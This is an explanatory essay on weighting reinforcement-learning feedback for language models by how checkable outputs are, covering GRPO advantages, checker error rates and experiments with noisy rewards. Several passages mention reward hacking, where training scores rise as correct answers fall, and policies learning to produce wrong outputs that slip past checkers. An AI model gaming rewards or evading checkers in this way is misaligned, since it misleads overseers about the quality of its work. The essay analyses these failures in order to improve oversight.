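# Weighting training feedback by how checkable a model's outputs are

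## How feedback trains a language model, and the argument for weighting it

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers first train it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of writing. They then train it further, in a series of stages called post-training, to answer questions, write code and follow instructions. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, something scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

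The scores used in training come from different sources. A computer program can be run against tests, and a formal proof can be run through a proof checker. Strategic or medical advice can't be checked this way, so a person or another model has to read it and form an opinion. One proposal is to give scores from tests and proof checkers more weight in training than scores based on opinion.

### Policy, reward and the update

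The policy is the language model in training, treated as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. The reward is the number that training assigns to an output and tries to increase. The checker is the program, proof checker, model or person that judges the output. In older uses of reinforcement learning, an agent takes many small steps in an environment and collects reward along the way. In the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes a simpler arrangement for language models, in which an episode is usually one prompt and one complete output, and the output receives a single reward.

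The algorithms that Lambert covers under the name of policy gradients all share one shape:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the output, $\theta$ the model's adjustable parameters and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that the policy produces this output for this prompt. The gradient term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction to move the parameters to make the output more probable. The advantage $A$ is how much better the output scored than the policy's average on the same prompt. The parameters move in the gradient's direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative, with a larger step the further the advantage is from zero.

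Comparing a score with an average matters because the score alone carries little information. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) gives the example of a score of 0.7, which could be a very good result on a hard question or a poor one on an easy question. Subtracting the average also allows training to use the wrong outputs. If correct outputs earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0, and training multiplies the gradient by the raw reward, the wrong outputs contribute nothing to the update.

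The formula has no term for whether the score was right. When a checker gives a bad output a high score, the update makes that output more likely, and it applies the same multiplier as it would for a good output with the same score.

### Rewards from people and rewards from programs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was first developed for tasks whose goals are hard to write down. Nobody has a formula for a considerate reply, but most people can say which of two replies they prefer. Lambert describes the procedure in three steps. Developers first fine-tune the model on example answers so that it responds to questions in a usable form. They then collect human preferences between outputs and train a reward model to predict those preferences as a score. Finally, the model generates outputs for a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a policy-gradient update adjusts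 the model based on the scores. For InstructGPT, whose methods OpenAI also used for ChatGPT, developers used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

The rater in this procedure may prefer the worse output, and the reward model may mispredict the rater's preference. Lambert calls the resulting reward a proxy at best. Developers commonly add a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its starting point.

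Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the objective of RLHF but replaces the reward model with a verification function. The function compares the answer to a mathematics problem with a known answer, or tests whether a text obeys a checkable instruction, and returns a binary result. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an open model from the research institute Ai2, introduced the name and described a small first run, with about 10,000 prompts by Lambert's count. The Chinese company DeepSeek then applied RLVR on a large scale to train its reasoning model R1. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) describes the now common recipe: several attempts per problem, a binary verifier, and a policy gradient that weights each attempt. The rapid gains have come especially in code and mathematics.

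*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) surveys both methods, along with variants in which an AI model supplies the preferences, and concludes that they differ mainly in what the reward stands for and much less in the structure of the algorithm. Developers can therefore combine them. The last stage of R1's training, for example, mixed verifiable rewards on reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences. Developers who do this have to decide, if only by default, how much each source of reward counts.

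Lambert describes some newer recipes, including the one for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, in which developers train specialist models by domain (more than ten in Nvidia's case) and then distil them into a single student. The weighting decision then presumably becomes how much the student should learn from each specialist.

### One group, worked by hand

An advantage needs an average to compare with. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind most early RLHF, gets it from a second network that predicts the reward and is typically about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The algorithm samples a group of outputs to the same prompt, scores all of them, and computes for each output $i$ with reward $r_i$

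$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

GRPO compares each output's reward with the average for its group. Every output in the group answers the same question, so the question's difficulty cancels out. The original experiment used a pool of about 144,000 mathematics questions and sampled 64 outputs for each question. The model's accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. The rewards came from a learned reward model. GRPO has since become closely associated with RLVR, but its calculation works with any numerical rewards.

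If the checker accepts two outputs in a group of four, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5, and the standard deviation is also 0.5 because every reward is 0.5 away from the mean. Each accepted output has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and each rejected output has an advantage of (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. The update raises the probability of the accepted outputs and lowers that of the rejected ones. All tokens in an output share its advantage, so the update also raises the probability of any clumsy step in an accepted solution.

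Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) give the general formula in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*. If a share $\rho$ of the group is correct, each correct output gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/\rho}$ and each wrong one gets $-\sqrt{\rho/(1-\rho)}$. With one success in four attempts, the success gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. When all four succeed or all four fail, every reward equals the mean, so all advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

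The same algebra yields a factor of $\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$ on the update from the whole group, which is largest for prompts on which the policy succeeds half the time. Ordinary GRPO therefore already weights prompts by how hard they are for the current policy, and a weight for checkability would come on top of that.

### A program and a piece of advice

Suppose a user asks for a program that reads a file of invoices and returns the total each customer owes. Training can test every attempt on invoices with known totals. If two of four attempts pass, the advantages are the same as in the group above.

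Suppose a bakery owner asks whether to open a second shop, and the policy writes four pieces of advice. Nobody will know for a year how the decision turned out, and even then the accounts will show only the results of the option the owner chose, which also depend on rent, the weather and competitors. A rater or a reward model has to score the advice during training, before the outcome is known, based on how sound each piece looks.

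Suppose the reward model barely separates the four outputs, scoring them 0.51, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.49. The mean is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as the tests produced for the invoice program. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap, so a near-tie between opinions gets the same advantages in the update as a clean pass or fail.

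In its simplest form, weighting would restore a difference between the program and the bakery advice by multiplying each advantage by a number $w$ between 0 and 1 that depends on how checkable the output is. With $w = 1$ for the program and $w = 0.25$ for the advice, the program keeps its advantages of ±1 and the advice drops to ±0.25. *Don't Let Gains FADE* treats the overall magnitude of the gradient as an implicit change in the learning rate. On that view, the advice trains at roughly a quarter of the program's learning rate. Where nobody can check the answer, Verma would leave out reinforcement learning and train the model to imitate good examples, which is close to setting $w = 0$.

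### The argument in four premises

The case for weighting needs all of the following to hold.

1. Outputs differ in how checkable they are, that is, in whether an available checker can establish their correctness accurately and at acceptable cost.
2. Feedback on checkable outputs is more often right than feedback on other outputs.
3. Learning from wrong feedback does harm that more data does not undo.
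4. Scaling the training signal by checkability removes more harm than it causes.

Premise 1 seems obvious from the invoice program and the bakery advice, and some developers already build on it. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), on a model that handles both images and text, describes a reward system with one branch for tasks whose correctness it can assess reliably and another for tasks it has to guide with preference models and constraints. Tasks between these two extremes could weaken the premise. In rubric-based training, a judge model scores an open-ended answer against a list of criteria, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) classes the result as a semi-verifiable reward. If such judges could score the bakery advice as accurately and easily as tests check the program, the two would not differ in checkability, and there would be no basis for weighting their feedback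 differently.

Premise 2 has practical content when a developer sorts outputs by kind, such as code and mathematics versus advice, and predicts that feedback on code will contain fewer errors. If "checkable" instead means that the checker gets the verdict right, the premise is true by definition and gives the developer no guidance. Verma gives the usual reason for expecting fewer errors, which is that the verdict comes from a program and not from a neural network that the policy can fool. But *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that automatic verifiers accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones. For example, an invoice program can pass every test and still mishandle refunds if no test contains one. Verma also reports a case of reward hacking, or raising the reward without doing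 the task, in which the training score held at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The premise is false wherever the tests in use are wrong as often as the raters, and it could hold on average while failing for many particular tasks.

*Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback* (2026) states Premise 3 most plainly. It presents a method in which language models write questions, answer them and judge the answers, and argues that a low-confidence judgement may be wrong, so a strong update on it can reinforce the error. The premise depends mostly on the words "more data does not undo". If raters occasionally pick the worse piece of bakery advice at random, their mistakes largely cancel over enough comparisons, so collecting more helps. If they favour advice that sounds confident, more comparisons reinforce the same mistake. The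 premise therefore fails if most errors are the kind that cancel.

The argument for weighting also fails if training can correct for the errors directly. Cai and colleagues use the rates at which a verifier wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects outputs to compute a substitute reward that gives, in expectation, the same update as true rewards. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* claims more broadly that post-training is robust to erroneous rewards. The study examines whether a verifier's agreement with a stronger reference verifier predicts how well the trained policy performs, but it does not establish which errors cause which outcomes.

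Someone can accept the first three premises and still doubt the remedy. *Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback* multiplies each update by a quality score for the question and by the confidence of the models that judged it, and keeps the product between 0.1 and 1. The floor of 0.1 is there because discarding uncertain samples would reduce exploration, so the design already accounts for one drawback of reducing their weight. If updates on business advice are scaled to a quarter of their size, the policy may also stay bad at business advice, or may drift towards the kinds of output that get full weight. Premise 4 is false if such losses exceed the damage that the smaller updates prevent.

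*More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026), on hallucinations in models that take images as input, compares its main method with a baseline that uses the opposite rule, giving extra weight to items on which people do badly. The weight is $1 + \lambda(1 - a)$, where $a$ is human accuracy on the item and $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1, so at $\lambda = 1$ an item that no human got right counts double. The baseline can do this because its rewards come from a correctness verifier and do not depend on the people who struggled. Readers will not catch mistakes in outputs they cannot check, which is a reason to train harder on those outputs when accurate feedback exists. A weight tied to how easily people can check an output would shrink the training signal in those cases, whereas a weight tied to the accuracy of the checker in use would not.

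## What it means for an output to be checkable

The argument for weighting assumes that some outputs are more checkable than others. Whether an output is code or advice is only a rough guide to how checkable it is. A program without tests can be hard to check, and advice to a bakery owner may include a loan repayment that anyone can check with a calculator.

### Output, checker and budget

Premise 1 requires an accurate verdict without using too many resources, so checkability depends on the output, the checker and the resources available. A computer with a stock of invoices and known totals can check the invoice program in a second. A rater who can't read code can hardly check it, but might manage given a week to work through the invoices by hand.

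Accuracy has to cover both kinds of verdict. If 95% of a policy's programs are correct, a checker that accepts everything is right 95% of the time, yet it gives every output the same reward and the policy learns nothing. The definition therefore needs two limits. Let $C_b$ be a checker working within a budget $b$ of time or money. For outputs of some kind, it should satisfy

$$\Pr(C_b \text{ accepts} \mid \text{output wrong}) \le \alpha, \qquad \Pr(C_b \text{ rejects} \mid \text{output correct}) \le \beta$$

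with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both small. The probability on the left is the false positive rate, and the one on the right is the false negative rate. They describe many outputs of one kind, since a single verdict is simply right or wrong. A developer can estimate them by running the checker on a sample of outputs whose correctness is already known. Such a sample also puts Premise 2 to a real test, because it can reveal many errors on a kind of output where the developer expected few.

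A checker may also use up its budget without reaching a verdict. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), on AI agents that audit one another's claims, defines verification so that an audit can pass, fail or be inconclusive. The result depends on how many claims the budget covers and on what rules and limits the agents share. The auditor picks claim types at random from a fixed list. If one type out of ten contains an error and the budget covers three, the audit covers the faulty one with probability 3/10. Training has to assign a number to an inconclusive result. Treating it as a rejection is the cautious choice, but it penalises correct outputs that take long to check.

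The budget matters when the checker is itself a language model. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* puts the cost of marking 1,000 medical answers at $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, which judged one criterion at a time, and at $0.45 with the open-weight model Gemma 4 26B, which judged up to three at once. At those prices, marking 96,000 outputs costs about $12,800 with Opus and about $43 with Gemma. The researchers used the expensive judges only for evaluation because training with them would have cost too much.

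### Truth and agreement

The invoice program either handles refunds correctly or doesn't, whatever anyone is able to find out about it. Some definitions of verifiability concern this underlying fact and leave the checker out. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, makes verifiability a property of the task, based on how far the prompt settles the answer:

$$R^* = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}$$

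Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the target output before anyone sees the prompt, and $I(X;Y)$ is how much of that uncertainty the prompt removes. If $R^* = 1$, the prompt fixes the answer and Majumdar calls the task fully verifiable, as with formal proofs, arithmetic and code with a complete specification. (Many different programs can meet one specification, so for code the measure has to treat programs that behave alike as the same output.) Otherwise, the gap $1 - R^*$ can come from missing information that somebody could supply, from matters of taste or judgement that have no fixed answer, or from both. Medical diagnosis is missing only information, and more tests can help, so Majumdar classes it as ideally verifiable. Open-ended advice also depends on judgement and counts as unverifiable.

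The distinction helps explain why some tasks are hard to check. More information about the bakery would help a rater judge the advice on a second shop, but it wouldn't settle how much risk the owner ought to accept. But $R^*$ leaves out too much to be a good basis for weighting feedback. A program itself determines whether it ever stops running, so $R^* = 1$ for that question, but no algorithm can answer it for every program. A biopsy may make a diagnosis verifiable, but a checker that scores a written case during training can't order one.

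Agreement among raters is also a poor substitute for correctness. Ten raters may all prefer the bakery advice that sounds most confident simply because they share a taste for it. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* separates agreement from correctness by imagining an oracle that always gives the true verdict and treating every actual judge, human or model, as an approximation to it. The study measures agreement with three strong reference models and notes that these may share biases. Two human experts reviewed 50 of one reference model's verdicts and found no errors, which is some reassurance about that model, but a sample of 50 could easily miss an error rate of one or two per cent.

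### Wei's asymmetry of verification

Checkability is easy to confuse with how much work an answer takes to check compared with producing it. The best-known account of that comparison is AI researcher Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). A Sudoku takes a long time to solve and almost no time to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as checking the sum. Checking can also take far longer than producing an answer. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

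*Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) compared the effort of finding and verifying answers on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The language model GLM-4.5 made about 75 tool calls to find a candidate answer and 18 to verify one. The same paper gives software security as an opposite case, because writing a program may be fairly easy while showing that it has no vulnerabilities can require a full audit. Wei's example of a website that any layperson can quickly see is working therefore depends on what "working" includes, since a visitor can tell that the pages load but not that the passwords are safe.

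The comparison also depends on which checking methods people know. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested language models as checkers of their own and other models' solutions and found that they verified more accurately on tasks where they solved more problems. On Sudoku, 3SAT logic puzzles, and two sets of mathematics problems, the models verified unusually well relative to how well they solved. The paper attributes the puzzle results to the existence of a fast check and says that a matrix product offers no such shortcut, but there is one if a tiny chance of error is acceptable. One can test whether $AB = C$ by choosing a random vector $r$ of zeros and ones and comparing $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, this takes about three million multiplications, against a billion for the usual way of computing the product. A wrong $C$ passes one such test at most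 half the time, and twenty independent tests less than once in a million.

Wei also points out that an answer key or a good set of tests moves the work of checking to an earlier stage. If an expert takes half an hour to solve a problem, and training then samples 64 attempts at it, as in the original GRPO experiment, the expert's time comes to about 28 seconds per attempt.

From these examples Wei derives what he calls verifier's law, which holds that AI becomes easier to train on a task in proportion to the task's verifiability. He lists five properties that make up verifiability:

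1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Fast to verify: checking one solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable to verify: many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. Low noise: the verdict follows the quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: solutions to one problem are easy to rank by quality.

The budget in the definition above covers speed and scale, and the error rates cover low noise. Objective truth is close to what Majumdar measures, but Wei describes it in terms of agreement, and raters can agree and still be wrong. Continuous reward is separate from correctness. Tests on the invoice program may return only pass or fail and still be right every time, and a rater can rank four pieces of advice on a fine scale and have the order backwards.

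Wei's evidence for the law is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that most of these are easy to verify. He also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. That weakens the evidence, because popular benchmarks would contain few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison. The law is plausible as a rough generalisation about where training makes fast progress. It doesn't cover what happens when a model is also trained on tasks that lack the properties, which a developer needs to know when choosing how to weight feedback.

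### From formal proof to free advice

Outputs can be put in a rough order by how much judgement the checker has to add.

Formal proofs, such as a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, are at the most checkable end of the range. They are written in the language of a proof checker, a program that tests every step against fixed rules. If the checker accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the stated assumptions, but the theorem may not express what the user wanted to know. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) names Lean and Isabelle as checkers that can supply rewards for mathematics.

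A program with tests, like the invoice program, comes next. Running the tests requires no judgement, but somebody had to decide which invoices to try, and the tests cover only those.

Comparing an answer with a reference comes third. For a competition problem whose answer is 42, the checker compares only the final answer, so a faulty derivation that happens to reach 42 gets full reward. *Rethinking verifiability*, an essay on forms of verification, distinguishes problems that come with their own tests from problems checkable only with privileged information such as an answer key. A developer with the key can check outputs during training, but a user with a new problem of the same kind has no key to check against. The order of these middle steps isn't strict, since a reliable answer key can give more accurate results than a few careless tests.

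Further along are outputs that a judge marks against a rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, gives the reason for using them: for most real-world tasks, no program can verify whether an answer is correct. A rubric splits the judgement into smaller questions. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* uses the scoring rule of HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations:

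$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $v_j$ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. Criteria with negative weights describe faults. The numerator is the sum of the weights of all criteria met, and the denominator is the sum of only the positive weights, so an answer that meets every positively weighted criterion and has none of the faults scores 1.

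Suppose a rubric for the bakery advice gives +5 for comparing the second shop's likely sales with its rent and wages, +3 for asking who would run the first shop, and −4 for promising a profit without any basis. An answer that makes the comparison, forgets to ask about the first shop and promises a profit meets the first and third criteria. It scores

$$\frac{5 + 0 - 4}{5 + 3} = \frac{1}{8}$$

Without the promise, it would score 5/8, and an answer containing only the promise would score −1/2. Negative scores are a normal result of the rule. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) applies HealthBench with weights from −10 to +10. It allows negative scores for single conversations and clips only the average to the range from 0 to 1.

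The arithmetic is exact, but it depends on judgements. If the judge overlooks the promise of profit, the score rises from 1/8 to 5/8. The people who write the rubric also choose the criteria and weights, and an answer can meet every good criterion and still be poor advice, for example if it recommends a shop on a street that is about to close for roadworks.

Rubrics can be stricter. *CL-bench* (2026), which tests how well models learn from material in the prompt, counts a task as solved only if the answer meets every criterion, and its tasks average 16.6 criteria each. Under this rule, a single error by the judge can fail a correct answer. If the judge recognises each met criterion 95% of the time, independently, a perfect answer to a task with 17 criteria passes only about 42% of the time ($0.95^{17}$). Under the HealthBench formula, the same judge would lower the answer's score a little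 and seldom fail it outright.

Free-form advice is the least checkable kind of output. A rater or reward model scores it as a whole, without a list of criteria to show the basis for the score, so a developer who doubts the score has little to examine.

Outputs within one field can differ in how checkable they are. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes four sources of reward for coding agents, which are models that carry out programming tasks over many steps. The team uses tests for general coding, rubrics for the visible parts of websites, users for real-world tasks and an automated agent for long projects. A developer who gave all code the same weight would be treating these four checkers as equally accurate.

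### Checks that work in one direction

A failed test gives more information about whether a program is correct than a passed one, because a correct program must work on every valid input. One wrong total for a valid invoice is enough to show that the invoice program is incorrect, but it could return the right total for a thousand invoices and still fail on the next.

Testing a program on every input is rarely possible. A program that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has $2^{64}$ possible inputs, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need about 585 years to try them all. A formal proof can cover all inputs at once, but only if somebody has written down exactly what the program should do.

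Tests with correct expected results produce no false negatives on programs that always give the same output for the same input. Their false positive rate depends on which inputs they cover. Comparison with a reference often has the opposite weakness of rejecting correct answers. For example, if the key contains 1/2 and the checker compares characters, an answer of 0.5 fails. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* overlooks such errors when it describes wrong solutions that pass verification as the only way RLVR can fail.

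A single weight per output is harder to justify when a check is one-sided, meaning that its passes and failures are not equally reliable. If a program fails a well-made test suite, that result deserves full trust, but a pass deserves somewhat less. Assigning one weight to all "code with tests" ignores this difference.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Many hopes for supervising capable AI rest on the idea that judging work takes less skill than doing it. Jan Leike, an AI alignment researcher, argues for this idea in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He says people are bad at finding subtle bugs in a large codebase, but if a second model points out a possible bug, a person can fairly easily tell whether it is real.

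John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disputes the general claim that checking is easier than producing. Part of the claim's appeal comes from computer science, where NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most researchers believe that some of these problems can't be solved quickly. In the discussion of his post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth objects that NP includes only problems already selected for being easy to check, and argues that most real problems lie outside it. His example is choosing the refrigerator that best serves his long-term values. He couldn't write a test for that, and he couldn't even check a mathematical proof that one refrigerator was best, because he doesn't know his values well enough to tell whether the proof assumed the right ones.

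A commenter replied that the refrigerator isn't a computational problem, so its absence from NP shows little. The objection is fair, but some precisely defined problems also support Wentworth's point. For example, it is trivial to write a program that halts (eventually stops), such as one that just prints a word, but no general method can decide for every program whether it halts.

One answer to the halting example is that a customer who wants a program that halts can refuse any that are too obscure to follow, or demand a proof along with the program. In the comments, the disagreement then narrowed to cases with an adversary, who chooses what to supply in order to get past the checker. An honest programmer can keep to simple code that is easier to check, but a dishonest one can hide a single flaw anywhere, so the checker has to look everywhere. Leike's arrangement helps here if the second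 model finds the flaw, because confirming a flaw that someone has pointed out is much easier than ruling out all flaws. If the second model reports no flaw, the checker still doesn't know whether one exists.

If some wrong outputs get past the checker, training will tend to make the policy produce more of them, much as an adversary would, even without any intention to deceive. The checker's error rate measured early in training may therefore understate its error rate at the end. The Qwen Team reports that verifying complex solutions has become harder than generating them for today's coding agents, and concludes that no fixed reward function stays effective as the policy improves. Its experiments cover only coding tasks and the team's own reward designs, so they can't establish a claim about every fixed reward function. A proof checker applied to a well-stated theorem looks like an exception.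 The warning is reasonable for tests and rubrics, so developers who use them should measure checkability again as training goes on.

Another commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* distinguished the claim that checking is easier than producing from the claim that checking is easy, which the debate tends to conflate. A buyer may miss serious faults in a refrigerator but still be far more likely to spot them than to build a better refrigerator. The relative difficulty of checking and producing matters a great deal when deciding whether to delegate work. It hardly matters when weighting feedback, because the policy has already produced the output and training requires only an accurate verdict that can be obtained with the available resources.

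### Four cases

A completed Sudoku is about as checkable as an output can be. The checker confirms that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9, and that the grid keeps the digits printed in the puzzle. The second check prevents a policy from passing with the same valid grid for every puzzle. A short program can run both checks without ever accepting a wrong solution or rejecting a correct one, and a patient person can do so with few mistakes.

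The sum of two 900-digit numbers is just as checkable for a computer, even though checking it saves no work over producing it, because redoing the addition takes a tiny fraction of a second. A person with a pencil and little time could do a partial check by comparing remainders after division by nine, which are easy to find by adding up digits. A mismatch shows that the sum is wrong, but the check can miss errors such as two swapped neighbouring digits, because a swap changes the number by a multiple of nine.

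How checkable a claim that a program halts is depends on what the policy has to submit. If the policy submits only the program, a developer can run it for a minute, which confirms the claim if the program stops and leaves the question open if it doesn't. This check can confirm the claim but never refute it, the reverse of ordinary tests. If the policy must also submit a formal proof of halting, a proof checker can settle whether the proof is valid. So a developer can make some outputs more checkable by changing what the task asks for, but will then reject programs that do halt when the policy can't find a proof.

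Some parts of a plan for taking the bakery from one shop to ten are easier to check than others. A spreadsheet can check the cash-flow sums, a database can confirm the tax rate, and a judge with a rubric can see whether the plan deals with staffing. No checker available during a training run can establish whether the plan would work. As with the second shop, waiting for the result wouldn't fully settle that question either. A commenter on Wentworth's post lists zeppelins, supersonic airliners and hydrogenated vegetable oil among ideas that seemed good but whose defects emerged only after people had built and sold them, sometimes decades later. If a developer rewarded only the parts of the plan that a checker can settle, a plan with correct sums and a hopeless sales forecast would score as well as a good plan.

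## How errors in feedback change what is learned

A checker makes an error when it passes a bakery plan with correct sums but an unrealistic sales forecast. The harm from such errors depends on whether they are random or repeatedly affect the same kind of output.

### A checker that errs at random

Cai and colleagues give a simple model of an unreliable checker. Let $r$ be 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\tilde r$ be the reward that the checker actually gives. If the checker's false positive rate is $a$ and its false negative rate is $b$, a correct output earns $1-b$ on average and a wrong one earns $a$, which a single line can express:

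$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r] = (1-a-b)\,r + a$$

Training compares each reward with the average for the prompt. If a share $p$ of the policy's outputs is correct, the average observed reward is $(1-a-b)\,p + a$. Subtracting it leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r] - \mathbb{E}[\tilde r] = (1-a-b)\,(r-p)$$

With a perfect checker, the difference would be $r-p$. Errors multiply it by $1-a-b$, which is Youden's index, and the constant $a$ cancels. When the index is positive, correct outputs still get a positive advantage on average and wrong ones a negative advantage, so the policy moves in the right direction but in smaller steps. When the index is zero, the verdicts are unrelated to correctness, and when it is negative, the policy learns the opposite of what the developer wants. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, that the result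 is exact when training only subtracts the average. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which changes the size of the step but not its sign.

The derivation assumes that the error rates are the same for all outputs and that no feature of an output other than its correctness affects the chance of an error.

Suppose, using invented figures, that tests for the invoice program have $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.10$, and a rater of bakery advice has $a = 0.40$ and $b = 0.20$. The index is then 0.85 for the tests and 0.40 for the rater. Random scatter in an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so a signal half as strong needs four times as many samples. By that rule, the rater needs $(0.85/0.40)^2 \approx 4.5$ times as many samples as the tests to give an equally clear signal. If half of the outputs are correct, accounting for the slightly different scatter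 of the two sets of verdicts lowers the figure to about 4.3.

The gap is wider on hard prompts. If only one output in ten is correct, the rater needs about 9.5 times as many samples, because it accepts more than four wrong outputs for every correct one.

Premise 2 is that feedback on checkable outputs is more often right, but a checker that is right more often can have a lower index. If one output in ten is correct, a checker with $a = 0.02$ and $b = 0.90$ is right 89% of the time, and its index is 0.08. A checker with both rates at 0.15 is right 85% of the time, but its index is 0.70 and the policy can learn far more from it. The premise would be more useful if it were stated in terms of the two error rates, or the index, instead of the share of right verdicts.

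As for Premise 3, more data can undo any harm from random errors, at least in this model, so the case for weighting is weak when errors are random. Multiplying the rater's advantages by 0.25 shrinks the signal and the scatter by the same factor, so the policy learns about advice more slowly but no more accurately. A smaller weight could still help other tasks, because every task changes the same parameters, and scatter from the rater's verdicts can disturb what the policy learns from the tests.

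### What happened when researchers added random errors

Researchers have tested the model by deliberately flipping some of an accurate checker's verdicts. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) did this with rewards from unit tests in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. The policy's average test reward peaked at 0.892 when both error rates were 5%, 0.869 when both were 30%, 0.851 at 40%, and 0.781 at 50%.

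These results show less tolerance for errors than they seem to, because at an error rate of 50% the verdicts are random and their accuracy contributes nothing to the score of 0.781. Accurate verdicts account for at most about 0.12 of the score. The runs also used only one random seed, and the figures are peak scores, which make an unsteady run look better than it was. The peak even rose to 0.906 when the false positive rate increased from 5% to 15% and the false negative rate stayed at 5%, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little.

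The sweep doesn't show whether false positives or false negatives do more damage. With false positives at 50% and false negatives at 5%, the peak was 0.878, and with the rates swapped it was 0.896. But at 50% and 15%, the run with more false positives did better, peaking at 0.886 compared with 0.860. The paper warns against concluding from such swaps that one kind of error is generally preferable. Gupta and Joshi report a clearer difference from experiments by Rad and colleagues, also on code. At an index of 0.3, a policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

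Some models can learn despite a great deal of noise. In another experiment covered by the survey, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which leaves an index of 0.2. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.85% when trained without errors. However, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%, although the checker model predicts only slower learning at that index of 0.4.

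How errors are spread within a group also seems to matter. According to Gupta and Joshi, reversing every verdict in up to 15% of groups left the best score within 2 points of the clean run, but reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain this. When all eight outputs in a group are correct, accurate rewards give them all an advantage of zero, and reversing the whole group leaves it at zero. Reversing only one verdict gives that correct output an advantage of −2.65. With 10% of individual verdicts reversed, 57% of such groups would have at least one correct output marked wrong.

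In experiments by Cai and colleagues, training on noisy rewards in one subject lowered accuracy in another. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics and tested it on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Its accuracy fell from 73.9% to 43.9% after training on uncorrected noisy rewards but stayed at 73.9% after training on clean ones. Corrections built on the checker model restored the lost accuracy. Random errors can therefore do more than slow learning, but the outcome depends heavily on the model and the training algorithm. Gupta and Joshi mention one set of runs in which random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Those runs lacked the usual limit on how far one update can move the policy, and restoring that limit in a short test recovered about 6 points.

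### Gains from rewards without information

If rewards are unrelated to correctness, the expected update in the checker model is zero. Yet *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math, a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, can improve when trained with purely random rewards. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* cites two later papers that attribute the effect to clipping bias and contamination.

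Clipping limits how far an update can move the policy by capping the factor by which each token's probability may change, typically at 1.2 upwards and 0.8 downwards. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never hit the upper cap, since 1.2 times 0.9 is more than 1, but it can hit the lower one. Random rewards push such a token up as often as down, and clipping restrains only the downward pushes, so on balance the policy becomes more likely to do what it already did most often. If its usual way of solving problems is good, its scores rise. If the test data is contaminated, meaning that the model had seen the test problems or close variants of them before reinforcement learning began, training may only bring out answers that the model had stored.

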